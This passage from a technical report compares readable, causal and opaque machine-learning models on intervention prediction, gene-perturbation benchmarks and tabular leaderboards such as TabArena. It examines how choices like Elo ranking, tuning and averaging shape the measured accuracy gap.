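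They also chose the penalty strengths using accuracy in the test setting, the shortcut that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about. This can only help methods that have a penalty to adjust, so it makes IRM's failure more striking and SaCRL's lead less impressive.

Behnam and Wang's runs on three DomainBed datasets provide a new test of the 2020 result. IRM and ERM both scored 62.2% on PACS. IRM was 0.2 points ahead on VLCS and 0.4 behind on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 points on the three datasets, using a pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network instead and tested it on the photographs in PACS, SaCRL no longer led. It scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

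Choosing the right requirement may not be enough, because a network can satisfy it in training but not in new settings. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that most methods fail on the coloured digits for this reason. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, enforcing invariance instead worsened the network's representation of images from unseen hospitals.

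## When the test asks what an intervention would do

The previous section covered prediction in new places and for new groups of people. But managers, doctors and biologists often also need to predict what will happen if they change something themselves. A model can be excellent at ordinary prediction and useless for this, because it may rely on inputs that don't affect the outcome.

### Changing one input and leaving the rest

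The obvious way to put a what-if question to a trained model is to change one input and read off the new prediction. Suppose a factory assigns one worker to every ten units in a batch, and each unit takes 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. A typical batch has 200 units and 20 workers and uses 1,000 kWh. Because units and workers always rise together, several formulas fit the past data perfectly, including these two:

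energy = 5 × units

energy = 2 × units + 30 × workers

A manager wants to know how much energy batches of 300 units use. If someone enters 300 units and leaves the workers at 20, a combination that never occurs in this factory, the second formula gives 1,200 kWh, although the true figure is 1,500.

Zapata Gonzalez avoids the problem by passing the change through a causal graph. The procedure needs a fitted model for every variable that has parents:

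1. Set the chosen variable to its new value and ignore its own equation.
2. Follow the arrows, predicting each affected variable from the new values of its parents.
3. Stop at the target.

In the example, the number of workers rises to 30 and the energy to 1,500 kWh. An analyst whose model uses only causal parents can ignore the workers, but may still need the procedure. If larger batches also lowered productivity, and productivity affected energy, the analyst would have to update productivity first. For ordinary predictions, the parents' actual values are available, so Zapata Gonzalez uses only the last model in the chain. Predicting the parents as well would add error at every step.

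The second formula is right about some interventions. Once someone updates the workers to 30, it also gives 1,500 kWh. But if the manager asks about sending half the workers home during a batch of 200 units, it predicts 700 kWh. The factory would still use 1,000 kWh, and updating other inputs can't correct the error.

### Readable models with the true graph

Zapata Gonzalez tested the procedure on the simulated factory from the start of this report by asking how much energy 8,000 batches would use if each had 300 units. The simulation's equations gave the true answers. Models with all inputs received the new batch size and the old values of the other inputs, while the causal models passed the change through the graph. The table shows the total absolute error as a percentage of the total energy.

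| Model | Ordinary test, all inputs | Ordinary test, causal parents | What-if test, all inputs | What-if test, causal parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 9.50% | 41.5% | 6.19% |
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Neural network | 2.01% | 12.6% | 42.3% | 0.60% |
| XGBoost | 3.43% | 3.55% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
| Random forest | 7.81% | 7.64% | 8.66% | 0.68% |

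Among the models given all inputs, the random forest was the least accurate on the ordinary test but the most accurate on the what-if test. Every causal model beat its counterpart on the what-if test, and the two best were readable.

On the ordinary test, the causal restriction made little difference to the random forest and XGBoost and helped the GAM and symbolic regression, but it multiplied the linear model's error by almost 13. The likely reason is that energy follows a curve as batch size changes, and the number of workers happens to follow a similar curve, so it can stand in for the missing curve in a linear formula. The symbolic regression formula, which also relied on the number of workers, had almost the same error as the linear model, which fits this explanation. The accuracy lost by dropping non-causal inputs can therefore depend on the model class, so an analyst can't always estimate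 the losses from readability and causality separately and add them.

The what-if test also changed two things at once, because the causal models used different inputs and only they received up-to-date values. Batch size has no parents in this graph, so setting it to 300 produces batches just like those that happen to have 300 units. A model that relied on the number of workers should therefore predict about as well as usual if it received up-to-date values. Zapata Gonzalez didn't test such a model, so much of the gap may come from the outdated inputs.

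Four simulated benchmarks from other researchers, with four or nine variables each, were much harder. These are the median percentage errors:

| Model | Ordinary test, all inputs | Ordinary test, causal parents | Interventions, all inputs | Interventions, causal parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 24.3% | 25.0% | 112.3% | 104.7% |
| Neural network | 24.4% | 25.1% | 112.8% | 104.1% |
| XGBoost | 24.4% | 25.4% | 112.2% | 104.1% |
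| Random forest | 24.7% | 25.3% | 114.0% | 104.8% |
| Symbolic regression | 27.5% | 27.1% | 114.8% | 108.5% |
| Linear regression | 29.8% | 35.1% | 116.3% | 108.5% |

For the GAM, the causal restriction raised the error by 0.7 points on the ordinary test and lowered it by 7.6 points on interventions. The restriction again raised the linear model's error on the ordinary test far more, by 5.3 points. Requiring a readable model reduced accuracy very little on interventions, where the causal GAM's error was within about half a point of the best causal model's.

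The causal models did better, but all twelve models had a median error above 100%, which is what always predicting zero would score on this measure. Zapata Gonzalez doesn't explain the large errors. The interventions may have pushed the inputs beyond the range of the training data, where even a correct graph is not enough for accurate predictions. All the causal models had the true graph, and nobody checked how they would have done with a wrong one.

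### Predicting real gene experiments

Biologists can test predictions about interventions in cells. They use CRISPR tools to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and then measure the activity of thousands of others. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. That is far too many to test, so a model that could predict the results of untried experiments would be valuable. Liu, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue in *Learning genetic perturbation effects with variational causal inference* that causal models of gene networks have more potential for this than deep learning, which tends to overfit when data are scarce.

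Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models, five of which were foundation models pretrained on data from many cells. In one experiment, biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The main baseline needed no data on pairs at all:

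prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. None was better than a baseline that always predicts no change at finding interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain. The sum can't predict interactions, so a deep model might have been useful there. Several models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had altered.

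The researchers also had the models predict the effects of altering single genes that were not altered in the training experiments. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average result of the training experiments. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from interventions in another cell type. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell data helped only slightly. So data from other interventions improved these predictions more than a larger model class did.

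None of these models was a structural causal model, so the comparison doesn't test the causal restriction. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* includes a closer test, a baseline that infers a gene network from data and passes each change along it, much as Zapata Gonzalez does with a known graph. GEARS, a deep model, predicted more accurately than this baseline, but it was also one of the models that failed to beat the simple linear model consistently on data from the same screens. Propagation through an inferred graph may therefore be much less accurate than propagation through the true one, although the developers of GEARS built the baseline and had an interest in the outcome.

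### Did the comparison use the wrong measure?

Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the poor results came mostly from the error measures. A measure should clearly separate a nearly perfect prediction from an uninformative one, and they found that average squared error often doesn't.

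For example, suppose an intervention changes 20 of 1,000 genes by 0.5 each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20 × 0.25 = 5. A model that predicts half of each change, but is also off by 0.07 on each of the other 980 genes, has a total of 1.25 + 4.80 = 6.05. The model has a larger total error than the uninformative prediction, even though its squared error on the 20 genes that changed is only a quarter as large.

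Miller and colleagues used 14 datasets and better-calibrated measures, and found that deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear models, but beat the sum of single effects only in some cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had already repeated their test of pairs on just the most strongly affected genes and got the same overall result, so the objection is more convincing for single genes than for pairs.

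In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025), a talk responding to such criticism, two of the original researchers pointed out that scoring only the affected genes also has a drawback, because it doesn't penalise a model for predicting changes that never happen. They suggested predicting outcomes that biologists care about directly, such as how fast cells multiply.

Newer models have done better. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) reports that TxPert beat the sum of single effects on unseen pairs. TxPert uses a graph of known relationships between genes, which need not be causal.

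### A causal model of the cell

Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, provide more direct evidence for causal models. Their model describes how each gene's activity changes over time:

change in gene g = f_g(activity of all genes) + random fluctuation

An intervention alters the functions f, and its effects spread between genes as the simulated cell moves to a new steady state. This approach also allows feedback loops, in which two genes affect each other, while most causal graphs rule them out.

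The researchers tested the model on held-out pairs of genes from two experiments, scoring how well it reproduced the variation between cells in the 20 most affected genes. It beat most of its rivals on roughly 80% or more of the pairs. A version of the additive baseline with a learned correction came close in one experiment. The causal model helped most when two genes had an unexpected joint effect. When one gene's effect dominated the other's, adding the separate effects worked just as well.

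This is a success for causal modelling, but the model is not tightly restricted. Its functions f form a neural network in which any gene can influence any other, and Lorch and colleagues had to fit a linear approximation afterwards to interpret it. Their model also treats measurement noise separately, so its lead may not come entirely from its causal structure. Stańczak and Niazi found no study that isolates the effect of known biological rules by comparing a model that includes them with an otherwise equal model that doesn't. They also describe a neural model of gene dynamics that predicted held-out interventions more accurately than linear structural causal models, so a causal model can lose accuracy when its equations are too simple.

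### Do interventions help to find the graph?

Zapata Gonzalez's causal models started with the true graph, but biologists have to discover theirs. Interventions should help them do this. If genes A and B rise and fall together, either could be regulating the other. But if lowering A changes B, and lowering B doesn't change A, the influence must run from A to B.

In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) tested this on two types of human cell, with more than 160,000 cells of each type and interventions on 622 genes in one and 383 in the other. They scored a predicted link from gene A to gene B by how much B's activity changed after biologists lowered A's. They also checked how many real effects each method missed. Methods that used the interventions did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells. For example, GIES did not outperform GES, the version of the same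 algorithm that ignores interventions.

Part of the trouble was that most methods could not handle all the genes together, so the researchers split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group. A gene in one group could then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another. Feedback loops also caused problems because many of the algorithms assume there are none.

In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) looked for the conditions under which causal methods work. In clean simulations with ten genes, the two best methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for a standard method that ignores interventions. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, the best method was Mean Difference, a simple method that ranks links between genes by how much one gene's average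 activity changes when biologists alter the other.

Mean Difference also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells, where different methods produced networks with little in common. When the methods covered all 221 genes, even the two most similar networks shared only 4.8% of their combined links.

The scoring on real cells favours Mean Difference. Nobody knows the true network in these cells, so Sprengel and Velten judged links largely by the observed effects of interventions, which is almost what Mean Difference calculates. If A affects C only through B, Mean Difference reports a link from A to C. That link is a mistake in a map of direct causes, but it correctly predicts how altering A affects C. Mean Difference's success in the noisy simulations is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew the true network in those tests.

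A record of past results is enough to predict the effect of an intervention that biologists have already tried. They need the causal graph to predict the effects of new interventions and combinations, but no current method finds that graph reliably in real cells.

### Learning causes without a causal model class

A model may also learn about causes without having a causal graph built into it. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. This holds for any architecture and training method. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its causal model must be.

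The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. Take the earlier lung disease, which 20% of smokers have, and an agent that scores a point for each correct guess about whether a smoker has it. Without other information, its best guess is always "healthy". Now suppose that, in a simulation, someone gives the disease to a random share q of the smokers and tells the agent q. The best guess becomes "ill" when

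q + (1 − q) × 0.2 > 0.5

that is, when q exceeds 37.5%. An observer who sees the agent switch at 37.5% can solve the equation backwards and recover the 20%.

The points at which a good agent switches under further interventions reveal the causal graph. If everyone also takes the syrup that stops coughing, the agent still switches at 37.5%, which shows that coughing does not affect the disease. If preventing everyone from smoking would cut the rate of disease to 2%, the agent would switch at about 49% under that intervention, which would show that smoking affects the disease. An agent that switched at the wrong points would make avoidable mistakes under some interventions.

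The theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces such an agent. A model can score well on an i.i.d. test set, or in a few new settings, without being robust to many interventions. A robust agent's causal knowledge is also not necessarily readable. The observer in the example needed a separate experiment for each number.

The agent must know the causal relationships, but it can still use non-causal inputs. An agent that understands how smoking, the disease and coughing are related can use a patient's cough in an ordinary clinic and ignore it once everyone has taken the syrup. A model restricted to causal parents has to ignore the cough in both situations.

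## How leaderboard rules enlarge or create the gap

Leaderboards almost never test predictions about interventions, so a model that makes them well gets no credit. Organisers also choose the datasets, the rule for turning errors into a ranking, and how much tuning each method gets. Each of these choices can create a gap in scores between restricted and unrestricted models, enlarge a real one, or reflect it accurately.

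### Which tables get in

Erickson and colleagues built TabArena from 1,053 datasets that had appeared in 13 earlier benchmarks. They removed duplicates, images converted into tables and datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. These and other rules left 119 datasets, of which fewer than half (51) suited a random split. The first version of the leaderboard used only random splits and excluded the other 68, which needed a split by time or by group.

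As the blood-test example showed, limiting a model to causes can make it much less accurate on a random test set. The leaderboard does not create that loss, but the tables chosen for it leave out the conditions in which a causal model might predict as well as an unrestricted one.

Earlier benchmarks often used random splits even for tables unsuited to them, which can create a gap. Suppose a table holds ten visits for each of 1,000 patients, and each patient's outcome is the same at every visit. A random split puts some visits by nearly every patient into the training data. A flexible model can learn to recognise patients by their combination of age, postcode and blood type, and then repeat the outcome it saw in training. A tree with five leaves cannot do this because it can only sort patients into five groups. The flexible model may look almost perfect on the random split, but what it has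 memorised does not help it predict outcomes for new patients. BeyondArena's only readable entries are linear, so it is unclear how much of the gap in older comparisons arose this way.

Erickson and colleagues also excluded simulated data, as well as tables collected for causal inference and never used for real prediction tasks. Both rules make sense for a prediction benchmark, but simulations are the easiest place to check an answer about an intervention, because whoever wrote the equations can change one and recompute the outcome. *Beyond IID* describes a wider selection that includes temporal and grouped tables, but it also accepts only data published for a prediction task. Both benchmarks therefore fully count a causal model's losses on ordinary data without measuring its gains on interventions.

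Another TabArena rule excludes a table as trivial if several models share exactly the same best score. This rule would exclude any table where a readable model tied with an opaque one for first place. No table failed this test, so the rule didn't affect the published gap.

### Counting wins

Suppose a neural network beats a GAM on 19 of 20 tables. Its odds of winning are 19 to 1, so its Elo lead is

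400 × log₁₀(19) ≈ 511 points

The network's Elo lead is the same whether it wins 19 of the 20 tables by 0.001 each or by 0.1 each. If it wins those 19 by 0.001 and loses the last by 0.1, it keeps the same lead even though its average error is 0.004 higher than the GAM's. The 19 wins are real, but Elo can make a negligible difference in error look enormous. The live version of TabArena describes its leaderboards as "Elo-ranked", so Elo is the first number a visitor sees.

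Rankings by wins and by margins differ on real data too. *Distance from the Best*, evaluma's tutorial for benchmarking software, ranks 14 pretrained networks on 19 tasks that mostly use satellite images. One network wins often but tends to lose by wide margins, so it ranks third by Elo, seventh by average score and ninth by improvability, TabArena's measure of how far a method's error is above the lowest on each table.

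With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM change places depending on which of TabArena's measures one reads:

| Measure | EBM | LightGBM | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1202 | 1206 | Neither |
| Average rank | 24.9 | 24.8 | Neither |
| Improvability (lower is better) | 16.0% | 13.3% | LightGBM |
| Normalised score | 0.134 | 0.088 | EBM |
| Harmonic mean of ranks (lower is better) | 13.2 | 22.0 | EBM |

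A method can do well on the harmonic mean by excelling on a few tables, even if it does badly on others. The normalised score gives 1 to the best entry on a table and 0 to the median entry and everything below it, so a disastrous result lowers the score no more than a mediocre one. Both measures help the EBM, which does very well on some tables and poorly on others. Someone could choose a respectable measure to report that readable models win, lose or tie. After tuning and averaging, however, LightGBM leads on all five measures, so the choice of measure affects only how big the gap looks. LightGBM's normalised score is then about two and a half times the EBM's, while the EBM's error is only about 7% higher.

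A model's Elo rating also depends on which other models are entered. Suppose model A beats model B on 11 of 20 tables. With no other entries, A's rating is 35 points higher than B's. Then a weak model is added that beats A on four tables and B on one. If the ratings are fitted to all the results together, B's rating ends up about 14 points above A's, although neither model has changed.

Improvability preserves the size of the differences between methods, so it is better for judging how much accuracy a restriction sacrifices, but it has its own bias. It compares each method with whichever of the 44 entries scored best on that table, and nobody could have known in advance which entry that would be. Adding opaque models to the leaderboard can therefore raise the EBM's improvability even if none of them is better on average than those already there. Comparing the EBM directly with a single rival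 avoids this problem.

Significance tests address a different problem, which is that a lead might be due to chance. Erickson and colleagues use the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks. With 16 methods and 51 tables, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 3.2 places to be significantly different. On the full benchmark, the test can't separate the leading methods, which include both boosted trees and neural networks. But the test also uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of each win. If only two methods were competing, 33 wins out of 51 would be significant even if each win were by 0.001. To judge whether a gap matters, a reader needs the size of the error difference and a margin of uncertainty around it.

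### Tuning, averaging and new columns

TabArena's results show where the gap between the EBM and LightGBM appears. The last column uses the same rough conversion from improvability as before.

| Effort | EBM's Elo | LightGBM's Elo | Elo gap | EBM's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1202 | 1206 | 4 | 3% |
| Tuned | 1236 | 1450 | 214 | 7% |
| Tuned and averaged | 1292 | 1532 | 240 | 7% |

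Nearly all of the gap between LightGBM and the EBM comes from tuning. Tuning doesn't seem to have given LightGBM an unfair advantage, since each method was tuned over 200 random settings and the EBM's developers supplied its range of settings. The default settings seem to have hidden a real difference, though the untuned comparison is still the relevant one for someone who will never tune a model.

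Averaging copies of a model with different settings hardly changes the error gap between these two methods, but it can change a model's rating as much as switching to a different class of model. RealMLP gains 220 rating points from averaging, which is close to LightGBM's lead over the EBM. Without averaging, the top three entries on the main leaderboard would all rank below CatBoost.

Averaging keeps some readable models readable, but not others. For most methods, even with default settings, TabArena trains eight copies on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. The average of several GAMs that predict a quantity is another GAM, but the average of eight small trees is not a small tree. If each has eight leaves, a single tree that reproduces their average could need up to 8⁸ leaves, or about 17 million. The organisers would have to exempt short trees and rule lists from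 averaging, or they would be scoring a forest as if it were a readable model. With the exemption, a single readable model is compared with averages of several models. This enlarges the gap, although the extra accuracy is real for anyone who can accept an averaged model.

TabArena leaves out feature engineering, which means creating new columns from old ones. Suppose the risk of default depends on a borrower's total repayments on three loans, divided by income. Boosted trees can approximate this relationship from the four original columns, but an EBM with only pairwise terms can't represent it exactly, however much data it has. If an analyst adds the ratio as a column, the EBM needs only one curve. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that feature engineering could improve accuracy and change the ranking. Opaque models also gain from new columns, as TabFM-Auto did, so the effect on the gap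 is uncertain. But a readable model has more to gain when a new column replaces an interaction it can't represent.

People's effort is also harder to equalise than computing time. Bruce Hoadley, the credit scorer who disagreed with Breiman in 2001, called the problem the "ping-pong theorem". He said that if his team showed Breiman its data and its best result, Breiman could build a random forest that beat it. If Breiman then revealed the forest's score, the team could build a scorecard that beat the forest, so the winner would be whoever stopped last. Automatic tuning on a leaderboard gives everyone the same stopping point, but it also excludes the work that Rudin values most, in which people read a model and repair their data.

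### Small leads in a changing population

A complex model's lead in accuracy may not last, even if it was measured carefully. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that complex models get their extra accuracy from fine details of the data, which are the first to change, while the broad patterns that simple models rely on tend to persist.

Hand's best example uses data on 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. Hand fitted a decision tree and a linear discriminant, which is a weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off, to every second customer among the first 5,000. The tree did better at first, on test customers who had applied at about the same time as those in the training data. Its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer.

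The bank had to wait two years to learn how all of the first 5,000 loans had turned out, and by then it was dealing with roughly the 40,000th customer. The tree's advantage would therefore have been fading from the day the bank could first use the tree. A random test set would have given the correct gap for the original customers but overstated it for the later customers the bank would use the model on. Both models are readable, so the example is about complexity rather than opacity.

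Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the possible predictive power comes from comparing linear discriminants with the best published results on ten randomly selected datasets. The lowest share was 85%. Replying in *Comment*, Friedman (2006) used the same figures to point out that the linear method's error rate was at least 45% higher than the best published one on more than half of the datasets. On a dataset that involves classifying parts of images, the linear method's error rate was 8.3% and the best published rate was 1.4%. Friedman wrote that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office spends twice as much handling misdirected mail.

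Hand's *Rejoinder* (2006) accepted the ratio of errors as a sensible measure for postal codes, where the distribution hardly changes. But Hand wouldn't put much trust in a fall in error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% if the population might shift, since even a slight shift could outweigh the difference. Friedman and Hand largely agreed on the facts, but Friedman was thinking of science and engineering, and Hand of credit scoring and fraud detection.

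Friedman's second objection is harder to answer. He argued that analysts don't need an old method to guard against change, because they can penalise a modern method's complexity more heavily than gives the best score on the test data. Hand replied that if nobody knows how much extra penalty a problem needs, there is no reason to expect the penalised modern method to do better than the simple one. That is a fair defence of simple models as a default, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate after a change. The bank example doesn't show this either, because Hand didn't test a more heavily penalised tree.

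The comparison of ten datasets also favoured the complex methods because Hand used the lowest error published for each dataset. Many researchers had tried many methods on these datasets, so some of those results will have been due to luck. Hand warned that this problem gets worse as a collection of datasets becomes more popular, because more methods then do well on it by chance.

### One column for accuracy

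A leaderboard that ranks models only by accuracy gives no credit for anything else. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) analyses this using economists' idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. It treats a language-model leaderboard as a consumer who cares only about a model's rank. But someone who uses a model benefits from any gain in accuracy, even one that doesn't change the ranking, and also cares about the model's size, speed, fairness and robustness.

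In their example, a simple word-sequence model is right 78% of the time, an older neural network 81% and the leading large model 92%. Many people might prefer a small, fast model that is right 85% of the time, but a leaderboard gives developers little reason to build one. A readable model with 85% accuracy would be in the same position. The ranking would show that it scored seven points below the leader, but not the benefits of making it readable. Ranking models by accuracy alone treats any gap as a defeat, although it doesn't change the size of the measured gap.

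Users want different things, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that leaderboards let visitors set their own weights and re-rank the models, rather than adopt a better universal formula. They also suggest requiring developers to report figures such as model size and prediction time. TabArena already publishes training and prediction times, and could add the number of curves in an EBM or leaves in a tree, though these counts aren't comparable across model families.

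Models with nearly identical accuracy on a leaderboard can also differ greatly on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary ImageNet score was almost no help in predicting which copies would do best.

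Readable models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each model used a different variant from each such group. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied far more for other people in the same database. A model's accuracy for British people was only weakly related to its accuracy for the others (a rank correlation of 0.135).

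Even a causal model with the right equations can be underspecified. A standard model of epidemics has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 1.2 and D is 1, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the same time when the epidemic peaks, and the second predicts about 1.5%. Outside knowledge, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious, could separate the two versions, but no leaderboard based on the early data could.

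When many models tie on the test set, requiring the model to be readable or causal might select a better one without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues think that such constraints need not reduce ordinary accuracy. They distinguish this case from a real conflict, in which the most accurate model has to use a cue that will later disappear. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Removing the marks would lower the test score, because they carried information from the doctors' examinations.

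The image experiments change only the random seed and impose no causal or readable form, so they show that such a constraint could help but don't test whether it does. Readability alone may not be enough, since the linear genetic models were all readable and nobody could tell from that which of them would work for a new population.

### What rankings are good for

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of causal inputs on 16 tabular tasks, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but still defends their use. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that the main scientific result of benchmarks is the ranking of models. The ranking often holds on new data, even though the accuracy figures do not.

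The evidence comes mainly from images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares existing models' scores on the original ImageNet test photographs and on newly collected ones. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place in the ranking, although all of them lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage points. This counts against the fear that years of competition on one test set had made the ranking meaningless. Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The main network designs of the ImageNet era ranked the same when trained from scratch on ImageNot as they did on ImageNet.

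The EBM would therefore probably still rank behind LightGBM on another collection of randomly split tables. The 7% difference in error is less likely to stay the same, and an analyst needs to know the size of that difference to decide whether readability is worth the additional error.

The order itself also carries over only within limits. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) adds that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. Tabular foundation models don't meet this condition because they have learned from many other tables. Hardt notes that combined rankings over many different tasks are less stable than the old ImageNet ranking, and that adding weak models can change the order at the top, as in the Elo example above. The networks on ImageNot were all unrestricted, so we can't infer from their stable order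 where a causal or interpretable model would rank. A ranking can also stay the same after a distribution shift simply because the shift leaves the spurious correlations intact.

Accuracy still matters outside the leaderboard, because a model that makes fewer mistakes misdirects less mail and misses fewer tumours. A shared test set also stops inventors from choosing the comparison that favours their own method. That risk is as great with people who sell readable models as with those who sell opaque ones.

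### A fair test

A fair test would compare all four kinds of model (opaque or readable, with or without non-causal inputs) under the equal conditions described at the start. Models with the same permitted inputs would also share any columns an analyst had created. Averages of several models would have separate entries, so that a single tree would be compared with a single network as well as with an average of several networks.

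Results should be reported as differences in error with a range of uncertainty. Suppose a network and a GAM make predictions for the same 10,000 patients, and in 400 cases only one of them is right. The network is right in 220 of those cases and the GAM in 180, so the network is ahead by 0.4 percentage points. Because the models are either both right or both wrong on the other patients, the uncertainty comes only from those 400 cases, and the 95% range runs from about 0 to 0.8 points. An analyst could then say that the GAM makes at most about one extra mistake per 125 patients. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the difference depends on chance in training.

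The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on how readable the model has to be, so one readable entry is not enough to measure the loss. A curve of error against size would show, for example, how much accuracy a hospital gains by going from a tree with five leaves to one with 50. Hand drew such curves for 208 sonar echoes from metal or rock. For both trees and neural networks, the first step beyond guessing cut the error far more than any later increase in size. Each family of models needs its own error curve, because a tree with ten leaves and a GAM with ten curves are not equally hard to read.

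Finally, the test would report separate scores for random test sets, new settings and interventions. The blood-test example does this on a small scale, giving average squared errors for the full model and for the causal model, which does not use the blood test.

| Test | Full model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New laboratory, with five times the variance in measurement error | 1.50 | 1.00 |
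| A drug sets every blood-test result to the average but leaves the disease unchanged | 1.25 | 1.00 |

If the three rows are weighted equally, the causal model averages 1.00 and the full model 1.08, where lower is better. If the random test set gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, the full model leads with 0.68 against 1.00. The people who will use the model should choose the weights, because the weights determine which model ranks first.

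Organisers should choose the new settings as carefully as the weights. They should pick settings because they occur in the application, before anyone has seen which model they favour, and keep the labels from those settings out of the tuning. Interventions are the most expensive part to include, because the correct answers must come from real experiments or trustworthy simulations.

The readability part could start with little new computing. TabArena's original experiments took about 15 years of computing time, but Erickson and colleagues published the results, so a newcomer doesn't have to repeat them. They also offer a lighter version of the benchmark with one split per table. Somebody could enter an EBM limited to ten curves, or an optimal tree with at most ten leaves, and compare it with the existing opaque models on all 51 tables.
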